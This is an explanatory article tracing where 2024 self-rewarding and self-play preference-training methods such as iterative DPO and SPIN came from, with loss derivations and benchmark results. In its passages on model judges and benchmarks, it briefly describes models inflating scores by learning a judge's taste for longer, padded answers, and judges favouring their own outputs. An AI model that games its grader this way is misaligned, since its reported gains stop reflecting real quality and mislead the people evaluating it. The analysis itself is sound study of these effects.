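# Self-rewarding and self-play preference training in 2024: independent inventions or follow-on work?

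## Preference pairs, DPO and model judges before 2024

Self-rewarding and self-play preference training improve a language model by training it on comparisons among its own answers, with few or no new labels from people. Several groups published such methods between December 2023 and July 2024. The best known are SPIN, Self-Rewarding Language Models, Meta-Rewarding, and a looser family of methods that repeatedly apply a training method called DPO to pairs of answers that a model has judged. These methods share so many components that it is fair to ask where each group got them.

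Similar papers can arise in three ways, and the explanation may differ from paper to paper. In independent invention, two groups reach the same idea without either using the other's work. Follow-on work starts from an earlier paper's method and changes or adds a part. With a common cause, separate groups converge because the same tools became available to all of them. The obvious candidates for a common cause are DPO and the practice of prompting a strong model to grade answers, both public by June 2023.

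### From human comparisons to the DPO loss

A freshly pretrained language model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on good examples of the task. Good examples are expensive to write, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better, so the next stage uses preference pairs. Each pair has two answers to the same prompt, and a labeller has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected.

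Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the standard way to learn from such pairs. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. The SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and people pick one. Developers then train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score r standing in for human preference. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of people preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. Finally, reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers with high scores, under a penalty for straying:

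$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and π the model in training. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only accurate on answers similar to those it was trained on.

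All this involves several models and constant sampling during training, and it is often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective can do without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their derivation is short. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define a new distribution

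$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimise is then KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π* itself. It is the reference model with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

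Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)$$

and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) cancels. Put the model in training in place of π*, ask for the parameters that make the observed choices most likely, and the result is the DPO loss for a pair with chosen answer y_w and rejected answer y_l:

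$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

In this example, β is 0.1, the paper's default. The chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2, so the trained model gives it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. The rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3, so the trained model gives it about a twentieth of the reference model's probability. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The logistic function of 0.5 is about 0.62, so the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. The table compares this with the start of training, when the two models are identical, and with a case where the model ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one.

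| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight in the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

The last column is σ of minus the margin. It multiplies the training step, which raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, so pairs in the wrong order count for more. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model can degenerate into bad text. Only the gap between the log-ratios matters, so log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same 0.47, although both answers would have become less likely.

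When GPT-4 graded summaries of Reddit posts, DPO's beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. This was decent evidence at a modest scale, since the largest models had 6 billion parameters.

More important for the later papers, the DPO loss does not depend on who picked the winner. In one of the DPO paper's experiments, a fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings, and a sentiment classifier, rather than a person, sorted each four into six preference pairs. The model was therefore learning from machine-labelled comparisons among its own answers, though in a single round and on a toy task. In their discussion of future work, Rafailov and colleagues also asked whether "self-labeling from the DPO policy" could make use of prompts without labels, so the idea was available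 to anyone who read the full paper.

### Letting a model do the grading

A model judge is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. In June 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues gave the practice its usual name and its first systematic test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In pairwise choice, the prompt contains a question and two answers, and the judge picks one or declares a tie. In rubric scoring, the prompt lists criteria and the judge gives a single answer a mark, such as a number out of ten. Two scored answers can also form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen answer. Scoring requires fewer judgments when there are many answers, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. But marks can miss small differences, and they are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model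 changes.

A test of how well GPT-4's verdicts matched people's used 80 questions, answers from six models, and about 3,000 votes from 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students. On the opening questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% by chance.

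The widely cited 85% somewhat overstates GPT-4's agreement with people. It leaves out the cases in which GPT-4 changed its pick when the two answers swapped places, and it rests on 859 of 1,343 votes. Agreement also depended on how different the two models were, rising from about 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. Two answers from the same model will often be closely matched, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for self-training. The DPO paper reported a similar rate when people compared DPO summaries with PPO summaries. GPT-4 agreed with them 67% of the time under the better of two prompts, but they agreed with each other only 65% of the time, so there is not much of a human standard to match on close calls.

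The judges also had known biases. To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed the two similar answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%, and the inconsistent verdicts mostly favored whichever answer came first. The test was deliberately hard, as even people could not always tell the answers apart. A month earlier, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) had also found that swapping the order reversed GPT-4's verdict more often when the two answers had closer scores. A simple remedy is to ask the judge twice with the order swapped, and either count a win only if both verdicts agree or average the two.

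Length is harder to deal with. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. In the DPO experiments, however, GPT-4 with a plain prompt preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and gave DPO a 47% win rate, compared with 58% from people. Adding a request for concision to the prompt raised GPT-4's figure to 54%.

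Two other weaknesses matter for a model that grades itself. The first is that it may favour its own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and Zheng and colleagues thought they had too little data to tell whether the bias was real. The second is that GPT-4 graded mathematics poorly. It accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. When it first solved the problem independently and used that solution as a reference, it failed in 3 of 20.

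These biases persist, but they vary a lot with the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is within the range of chance. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports a milder bias, with the longer answer winning 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons.

### AI labels for a fixed reward model

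Developers were training on models' judgments well before the 2024 papers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) described how Anthropic trained an assistant without any human labels for harmlessness. The first stage had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each provocative prompt. A separate feedback model was given the pair as a multiple-choice question, with one of 16 written principles drawn at random, such as to choose the less harmful answer. The probabilities it assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" became the label.

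This produced 182,831 machine-labelled comparisons. Bai and colleagues combined them with 135,296 human-labelled comparisons of helpfulness, trained one reward model on both sets, and used it for ordinary reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model more harmless than models trained on human harm labels. After too much training, however, the model scolded users or added stock reassurances to most of its replies.

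*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) compared human and machine labels directly, which Constitutional AI had not done. In its version of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a large model, PaLM 2 L, read each pair in both orders, and the average of its two verdicts became the label for training a reward model. That reward model was then used to train a much smaller model. The paper first appeared in September 2023. In the version published at a 2024 conference, human raters preferred the RLAIF summaries to the SFT model's 71% of the time and the RLHF summaries 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the two methods were compared with each other, each was preferred 50% of the time. PaLM 2 L's labels matched human preferences on 78% of summary pairs, about as often as people match each other on that dataset (73–77%), and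 Lee and colleagues estimated that they cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF in statistical terms as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with an AI proxy. The open questions are how closely the proxy matches human preferences and how its bias affects the model trained on it.

In the main RLAIF recipe, as in Constitutional AI, the judge labels answers only once, before reinforcement learning starts, and those labels train a reward model that then stays fixed. The reward model has learned from the starting model's answers, and new answers look less and less like them as training goes on, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness. A developer could keep training new reward models, but that is slow. DPO has no separate reward model to retrain, so in iterative DPO a developer samples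 new answers from the latest model, has the judge label them and trains again.

The 2024 version of the RLAIF paper describes another method, in which the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. On a dialogue task, the judge was the same checkpoint as the model at the start of training, and human raters preferred the trained model to its starting point 66% of the time. This is close in spirit to self-rewarding, but because it dates from 2024, it cannot simply count as a forerunner from September 2023.

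### The benchmarks, and who grades them

Four benchmarks come up repeatedly in the 2024 papers. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

This number was very easy to push around. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model itself to be concise and its win rate fell to 22.9%; asked to give as much detail as possible, it scored 64.3%. Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts with three terms:

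$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(\text{model} + \text{length difference} + \text{instruction difficulty}\right)$$

They then set the length term to zero and average over the 805 instructions. The result is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With the same two prompts, the score now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models that had gone through preference training lost the most from the correction. The method dates from spring 2024, so papers from the previous winter could report only the raw win rate. Their gains on AlpacaEval 2 deserve some suspicion if the answers also got longer.

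MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. GPT-4 marks each turn out of ten, and the score is the average of the 160 marks. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) explains that GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a different version of GPT-4. According to *JudgeBench* (2024), the Arena-Hard prompt tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the other two. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, claims 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings at $20 per evaluation.

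The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ranked open models on tests with fixed answers, such as the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, so it needed no model judge.

So GPT-4 grades the first three benchmarks, and a similar judge often supplies the training labels as well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the same tools served both purposes. This speeds up research, but a model can then raise its score by learning the judge's preferences, including a preference for padding. Zheng and colleagues had seen that style alone can change a score quickly. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,000 selected conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3.

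## Iterative DPO: retraining on fresh answers

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for a fixed set of preference pairs. Iterative DPO instead retrains on fresh answers from the latest model. Xu, Lee and colleagues named the method in *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (December 2023), and most of the 2024 papers use the same loop.

### One round of the loop

Xu and colleagues, all at Meta, started from Llama 7B after SFT on 10,000 demonstrations. In the first round, they ran ordinary DPO on 10,000 pairs labelled by people. The second round required only 20,000 new prompts, with no further human answers or labels.

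| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | The round-one model and 20,000 prompts | Four answers to each prompt |
| Label | Each answer, on its own | A score from a reward model |
| Select | Four scored answers | One pair, with the best answer chosen and the worst rejected |
| Train | The new pairs and the original 10,000 | The round-two model |

The developer discards the two middling answers. Keeping only the best and worst probably makes the labels more reliable, since judges make more mistakes when answers are close in quality, but Xu and colleagues did not test other ways of picking pairs. A developer can repeat the four steps any number of times. Xu and colleagues ran two rounds, counting the ordinary DPO round as the first.

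DPO training needs a starting model, whose weights it updates, and a frozen reference model. Xu and colleagues started from the SFT model in both rounds, so the round-one model wrote answers but did not provide the starting weights for round two. They do not state which model was the reference in round two. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, kept the SFT model as the reference in every round. They contrast this with a 2024 variant by Hoang Tran, which used the model from the previous round.

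This choice matters more than it might seem. Recall that DPO's ideal result reweights the reference model's answers by exp(r/β). If the reference stays fixed and the rewards stay the same, every round aims at the same target. If the reference moves, each round multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β), and after T rounds the ideal result is

$$\pi_T(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

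which is the same as dividing the penalty strength β by T. Suppose β is 0.1 and the SFT model is equally likely to give two answers whose rewards differ by 0.2. With a fixed reference, the better answer ends up e² ≈ 7 times as likely as the other, however many rounds there are. With a moving reference, it is e⁶ ≈ 400 times as likely after three rounds. Real training does not reach these ideals, but Xiong and colleagues make the same point in general terms: the penalty limits each step while the steps add up, so in the end the reward dominates. A moving reference therefore allows more improvement, and also more exploitation of any mistakes in the reward.

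### Where the rounds came from

Teams doing RLHF had been working in rounds for years, a practice that *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) traces back to 2020. In each round, people compared the improved model's answers, and developers retrained the reward model on those comparisons before training the language model again. The retraining was meant to correct staleness, the reward model's loss of accuracy on new answers.

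Anthropic described a version of this, which it called "iterated online RLHF", in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in April 2022. It gave crowdworkers several snapshots of the model at once so that the new comparisons would cover a range of answers. According to Xiong and colleagues, both Anthropic and the Llama 2 team typically ran these cycles weekly.

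*Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of Meta's chat model. The team used only rejection sampling up to the fourth version, drawing many answers, keeping the best and fine-tuning on those. After that, they added reinforcement learning with PPO. They trained version three only on version two's samples, but in later rounds they also used the best samples from all earlier versions. Mixing old data with new, as Xu and colleagues did, was therefore already established practice by July 2023. The project took a lot of human work. By Xiong and colleagues' count, it started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected another 1.4 million.

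The direct ancestor of iterative DPO is smaller and cheaper. In November 2022, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, trained dialogue models on answers marked simply as good or bad. Good answers got the usual training. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a bad answer, the method sampled an alternative from the model's own top predictions and applied the loss

$$L = \log\left(1 + \exp(s_{\text{bad}} - s_{\text{alt}})\right)$$

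where s is the score the model gives a token before scores become probabilities. If the bad token scores 2 points above the alternative, the loss is about 2.1. If it scores 2 points below, the loss is about 0.13. Training therefore pushes the bad token below something the model already considers plausible, whereas simply lowering its probability could raise that of some rare, useless token.

Adolphs and colleagues then ran this in a loop. They fine-tuned the model, had it answer the training prompts again, labelled the new answers with a classifier trained on the original good and bad examples, added them to the data and retrained. The share of safe replies to toxic prompts rose from 94.5% after one round to 99.9% after two, and the share of replies that did not contradict the conversation rose from 95.3% to 96.5%. In open-ended dialogue, the average word-overlap score was 17.8 after both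 rounds, and the model did slightly worse on unfamiliar topics after the second. The 99.9% is less impressive than it looks because the same classifier labelled the training data and measured safety, though a separate safety tool confirmed the method's advantage over the alternatives.

Xu and colleagues give the Cringe Loss too much credit when they say it "first showed that iterative alignment methods can work well". Adolphs and colleagues, who introduced it, cite earlier work that trained in rounds on human preferences, and a 2020 method called unlikelihood training that learned from a model's own repetitive text. But the Cringe Loss work did combine nearly all the parts of the later loop: the model's own outputs, automatic labels, use of bad answers as well as good ones, and retraining. Three of the Iterative DPO paper's four authors had also worked on it, and some of them went on to Self-Rewarding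 Language Models, so this part of the history is clearly follow-on work.

Meanwhile, a group at Google had published a similar loop that learned only from good answers. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, posted in August 2023 by Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, divides training into "Grow" and "Improve" steps. In a Grow step, the current model produces many translations of each source sentence, and a fixed reward model scores them. In an Improve step, the model is fine-tuned on the translations that score above a threshold. Several Improve steps follow each Grow step, with the threshold rising from 0.7 to as high as 0.99. This reuses each batch of samples, which takes a lot of compute to generate.

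On a German-to-English test, ordinary supervised training gave an average reward of 70.9. One Grow step with four Improve steps raised this to 77.8, and a second Grow step with three more Improve steps raised it to 83.1. The second Grow step doubled the number of samples, so some of the gain may have come from more data. The same reward model filtered and scored the translations, but human raters also preferred ReST's translations to those of the supervised model.

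Gulcehre and colleagues call DPO concurrent work, so their loop of sampling, scoring and retraining did not derive from it. The idea of such a loop was circulating before anyone combined it with the DPO loss.

Xiong and colleagues arrived at iterative DPO in the same month as Xu and colleagues. They treated RLHF as a contextual bandit, a standard problem in learning theory where a learner sees a situation, picks an action and finds out only how good that action was. They asked when a learner should gather new comparisons and when it can rely on old ones. Iterative DPO was one practical way to implement the resulting algorithm, and they cite the Anthropic and Llama 2 rounds as motivation. Xu and colleagues cite this paper as concurrent, and the two groups seem to have worked separately. Xu and colleagues put DPO into the Cringe loop, while Xiong and colleagues put it into the RLHF loop.

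### What the second round added

The main evidence in Xu and colleagues' paper comes from an experiment on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training that supplies instructions, human comparisons and a reward model. Each trained model answers 805 prompts, and its score is its win rate, which is how often a model judge prefers its answer to that of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

Besides DPO, Xu and colleagues tested their own Pairwise Cringe Loss, which adapts the Cringe Loss to preference pairs. It multiplies the original loss by a gate:

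$$g = \sigma\left(\frac{b - \left[\log p(y_w|x) - \log p(y_l|x)\right]}{\tau}\right)$$

Here y_w is the chosen answer, y_l is the rejected one, and b and τ are settings. The gate closes as the chosen answer becomes much more probable than the rejected one, so training concentrates on pairs where this is not yet the case. DPO's weighting is similar, but Pairwise Cringe has no reference model and no penalty for moving away from one. The "hard margin" version replaces the smooth gate with an on-off switch. Binary Cringe applies the 2022 loss, treating chosen answers as good and rejected ones as bad.

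| Training loss | Win rate, round 1 | Win rate, round 2 | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary Cringe | 45.9% | 47.7% | 1.8 |
| Hard-margin Cringe | 47.8% | 49.9% | 2.1 |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% | 3.4 |
| Pairwise Cringe | 52.0% | 54.7% | 2.7 |

These are averages over three training runs. The SFT model scored 36.7% and a PPO model 48.5%. The second round of training improved DPO more than switching to the Pairwise Cringe loss did. Xu and colleagues present Pairwise Cringe as the best method, but its final lead of 1.1 points is small for a test with 805 prompts. Later papers mostly kept the iterative training and used DPO as the loss.

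Results improved in the second round with all four losses, so a fluke is unlikely. The cause is less clear, because the second round had not only fresh answers but also 20,000 additional prompts and a reward model that the first round of DPO didn't use. The paper doesn't test answers from the SFT model with the same prompts and reward model, which would have been a fairer test of freshness. The win rates are also not corrected for length.

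Xiong and colleagues controlled the amount of labelling more carefully, in experiments reported in a 2024 revision of their paper. A 13-billion-parameter reward model replaced human labellers, and the model being trained had 3 billion parameters. Offline DPO, which trains on a fixed dataset, got about 77,000 labelled pairs at the start. The iterative version got 25,000 at the start and used the other 52,000 labels on new answers over three rounds. Offline DPO reached an average reward of 2.15 and the iterative version 2.67. When GPT-4 compared the two on 100 prompts, the iterative model won 42, lost 13 and tied the rest. Its average answer length rose from 161 after the first round to 263 after the third, but offline DPO's was 241, so length is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

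### Why fresh answers help

The DPO loss only involves answers in the dataset, so training can separate a chosen answer from a rejected one while shifting probability to a third answer that nobody has labelled. Making a rejected answer less likely also does little good if the model would rarely have written it. When the pairs come from the current model, the rejected answers are mistakes it actually makes.

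Good answers may also be too rare to find in a single round of sampling. Xiong and colleagues consider sampling from the SFT model and discarding answers so that the rest match DPO's ideal result. When a typical answer's reward is 1 below the best possible and β is 0.1, the fraction kept is about e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000. If training instead moves towards the target in 11 equal stages, each sampling from the previous stage's model, the fraction kept at each stage is about e^(−10/11), or 40%. A few rounds can therefore reach answers that are too rare to find with any realistic number of samples from the SFT model.

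*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, May 2024) is the most careful test of the question. It compared offline training with online training, in which the model writes new answers for every training batch. Both used the same loss, IPO, which is a close relative of DPO. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced the human labellers and labelled one dataset. The offline method trained directly on this dataset. The online method used it to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled the new answers.

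Online training beat offline training on all four datasets, even though neither had more "human" information. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, it generally had the higher win rate. Its best win rate was also higher, though only slightly on two of the datasets. Tang and colleagues then checked several possible explanations.

One possible explanation for the advantage of online training was that it covers a wider variety of answers. To test this, the researchers saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. When the pairs were shuffled, most of the advantage disappeared, except on a dataset from Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled version came close to the online run. So in most cases, the model had to train on the right answers at about the stage when it was producing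 similar ones.

Another possible explanation was that the offline answers were not good enough. The team built a new offline dataset from the much better answers of the fully trained online model, but training on it improved the SFT model only slightly. Data close to what the starting model itself would write did help, and the first sampling step of the loop also provides such data.

Offline training did succeed at its own task. The offline models picked the preferred answer in 60–70% of the dataset's pairs, compared with just under 50% for the online models. The online models still wrote better answers, so learning to tell other models' answers apart is evidently different from learning to write.

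Iterative DPO falls between these two methods because it samples once per round rather than once per batch. *Beyond Human Data* (2023), a follow-up to ReST, draws the same distinction between standard reinforcement learning, which always samples from the latest model, and ReST, which samples from a fixed copy from the previous round. Tang and colleagues found that a little shuffling did no harm but a lot did, which suggests that slightly stale answers are fine and that a few rounds can provide much of the benefit. Their models were small and old by 2024 standards, with 770 million parameters in the main experiments, and their comparison did not control for the extra compute that online training uses.

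New labels from a reward model can help even when that reward model learned from the old pairs. Xiong and colleagues suspect that this is because judging answers is simpler to learn than writing them, so a reward model gets more out of the same data. They tested this by training a reward model on the offline pairs and letting it label new answers over several rounds, with no further labels from the stand-in for humans. This achieved a reward of 2.59, compared with 2.15 for offline DPO and 2.67 when the stand-in provided fresh labels.

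Newer work is consistent with this but less direct. *ReST-RL* (2025) reports that a method using freshly sampled continuations beat a combination of ReST and DPO on coding benchmarks, though the method also changed the training algorithm. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes four rounds in which developers collected a model's correct answers to hard prompts and used them to train the next starting model, which improved each time. They selected the answers by checking whether they were right, which is easier to trust than a preference score. In May 2024, *RLHF Workflow* (2024) still called iterative DPO "largely under-explored". The loop is now common, and *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) describes ReST as "commonly used in post-training".

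### An outside labeller that never changes

Xu and colleagues' loop trains only the language model. The separate AlpacaFarm reward model, already trained on human preferences, stays fixed as the answers change. The classifier in the Cringe Loss and the reward model in ReST were also fixed. This avoids the expense of new human comparisons like Anthropic's, but it brings back the problem those comparisons were meant to solve. Tang and colleagues found that their smaller preference model became less accurate as the language model moved away from the preference model's training data, and after a certain point more training made the answers worse.

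Fresh answers also don't correct a labeller's biases. When Xiong and colleagues ran three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model, its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 reached 30.5%, but its length-controlled win rate was 24.2%. They suspected that their reward model favoured long answers. Two rounds on AlpacaFarm were too few to show how much a fixed labeller can improve a model. The model now supplied its own answers, but it still did not help judge them.

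## SPIN: the model's own answers as the losing side

Xu and colleagues needed a reward model to pick the better of two answers, but SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning) needs no labeller. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, posted the method on 2 January 2024 in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024). SPIN reuses the dataset from supervised fine-tuning, in which every prompt already has a good answer. It always treats the dataset's answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

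One round has four steps:

1. The latest model writes one answer to each prompt in the dataset.
2. The developer pairs each new answer with the dataset's answer to the same prompt and marks the dataset's answer as chosen.
3. Training starts from the latest model and uses a frozen copy of it as the reference model.
4. The trained model writes the answers for the next round.

The rule works only if the model still writes worse answers than the dataset contains, even after SFT on that dataset. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the SFT model was asked how most commuters travel in Southampton. It answered that 55% drive, 23% take public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures it had probably made up. The dataset's answer says that it has no current data but that buses have historically been the most popular. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer also began by saying that it lacked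 current statistics, and it described the options without percentages.

### Deriving the loss from a two-player game

Chen and colleagues present SPIN as a game between two versions of the same model. Here π_t is the model after round t, π is the model being trained, y is the dataset's answer and y′ is an answer from π_t.

The "main player" is a function f that scores answers. It should give high scores to dataset answers and low scores to the model's answers, so the simplest goal is to make the average of f(x, y) − f(x, y′) as large as possible. But nothing stops the scores from growing forever. Chen and colleagues therefore minimise

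$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\right)\right], \qquad \ell(t) = \log\left(1 + e^{-t}\right)$$

The function ℓ is the logistic loss, which flattens once the gap is large, so widening the gap further lowers the loss only a little.

The "opponent" is the model that writes the answers. Its next version should write answers that f scores highly, without moving too far from the last version:

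$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[f(x,y)\right] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t\right)$$

This is the RLHF objective with f as the reward, π_t as the reference model and λ in place of β. The solution π is again proportional to π_t · exp(f/λ). As in the derivation of DPO, rearranging gives f = λ log(π/π_t), plus a term that cancels.

Chen and colleagues then allow only scoring functions of this form. Each one corresponds to a language model, and that model is also the best opponent against it. Training the scorer therefore produces the next opponent at the same time, and the two steps merge into one loss:

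$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\right)\right]$$

Since log(1 + e^(−t)) equals −log σ(t), this is the DPO loss with the dataset's answer as y_w, the model's answer as y_l and the previous model as the reference. The documentation for verl, an open-source training library with its own version of SPIN, also describes the two losses as equivalent.

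The game resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces fake data and a discriminator learns to tell it from real data. With a linear loss, SPIN's first step reduces to that of a variant called the Wasserstein GAN. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the logistic version is closer to the Relativistic GAN. They also cite Adversarial Preference Optimization, a 2023 method that trained a language model against a separate reward model. SPIN needs no separate discriminator, and DPO no separate reward model, because both score answers using the log-ratio of two language models' probabilities.

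The paper's other inspiration is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The comparison is looser, because either copy can win a game of Go, while SPIN always treats the older model's answer as the losing one.

### How different is SPIN from DPO?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance to DPO but call the methods "fundamentally different", for three reasons.

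One difference is that SPIN is naturally iterative, while DPO fits a fixed set of preferences in a single pass. This reflects how people had used DPO, and Xu and colleagues had already run it in rounds. Rounds suit SPIN well because it needs fresh answers whenever the model changes. But under SPIN's own theory, a single ideal round is enough when λ is 1, as the example below shows.

SPIN's novelty is that it requires only an SFT dataset, while DPO requires preference pairs. The loss still takes a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but nobody has to compare answers to produce them. SPIN's implementation stayed close to DPO. The code repository from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) builds on the Alignment Handbook, Hugging Face's collection of training recipes, and uses a data format similar to a standard preference dataset's. They also took their main setting, β = 0.1, from the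 Handbook.

The remaining reason is that SPIN can use other loss functions, such as the hinge loss, and looks like DPO only with the logistic one. That is true of the theory, but the experiments used the logistic loss. DPO's loss can also be changed, as IPO had already shown. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied SPIN's rule for making pairs to the losses from IPO and from SimPO, another relative of DPO. On Mistral-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, the SimPO version averaged 49.3% across ten tests in its second round, about the same as SPIN at its best, so the rule for making pairs and the loss are evidently separate choices.

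As Chen and colleagues ran it, SPIN is iterative DPO with an unusual source of preference pairs. The self-play game provides another way to derive the loss and some theory about what repeated training rounds should converge to.

### What the theorems prove

Theorem 5.2 describes when SPIN can stop. It assumes that ℓ is convex, never increases and slopes downwards at zero, and that some setting of the model's parameters exactly reproduces p_data, the distribution of dataset answers. If the model already matches p_data, leaving it unchanged minimises the loss for every λ; otherwise, there is at least one λ for which it does not.

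For the first half, suppose that the model matches the data. Then for any two answers A and B, it is equally likely that A comes from the dataset and B from the model, or the reverse. If a change to the model produces a margin of 1 in one case, it produces a margin of −1 in the other. The logistic losses are 0.31 and 1.31, which average 0.81, compared with 0.69 if the model doesn't change. Any preference between the answers raises the loss in one case by more than it lowers it in the other.

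For the second half, Chen and colleagues compare keeping the current model with switching directly to p_data. The two options have equal loss at λ = 0. As λ rises from zero, the loss for switching falls at a rate proportional to the sum of the KL divergences between the model and the data in both directions. That sum is positive unless the two distributions are identical, so switching has lower loss for any small enough positive λ.

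The theorem identifies a fixed point but doesn't prove that training reaches it. Chen and colleagues therefore claim more than the theorem proves when they write that SPIN "converges if and only if" the model matches the data.

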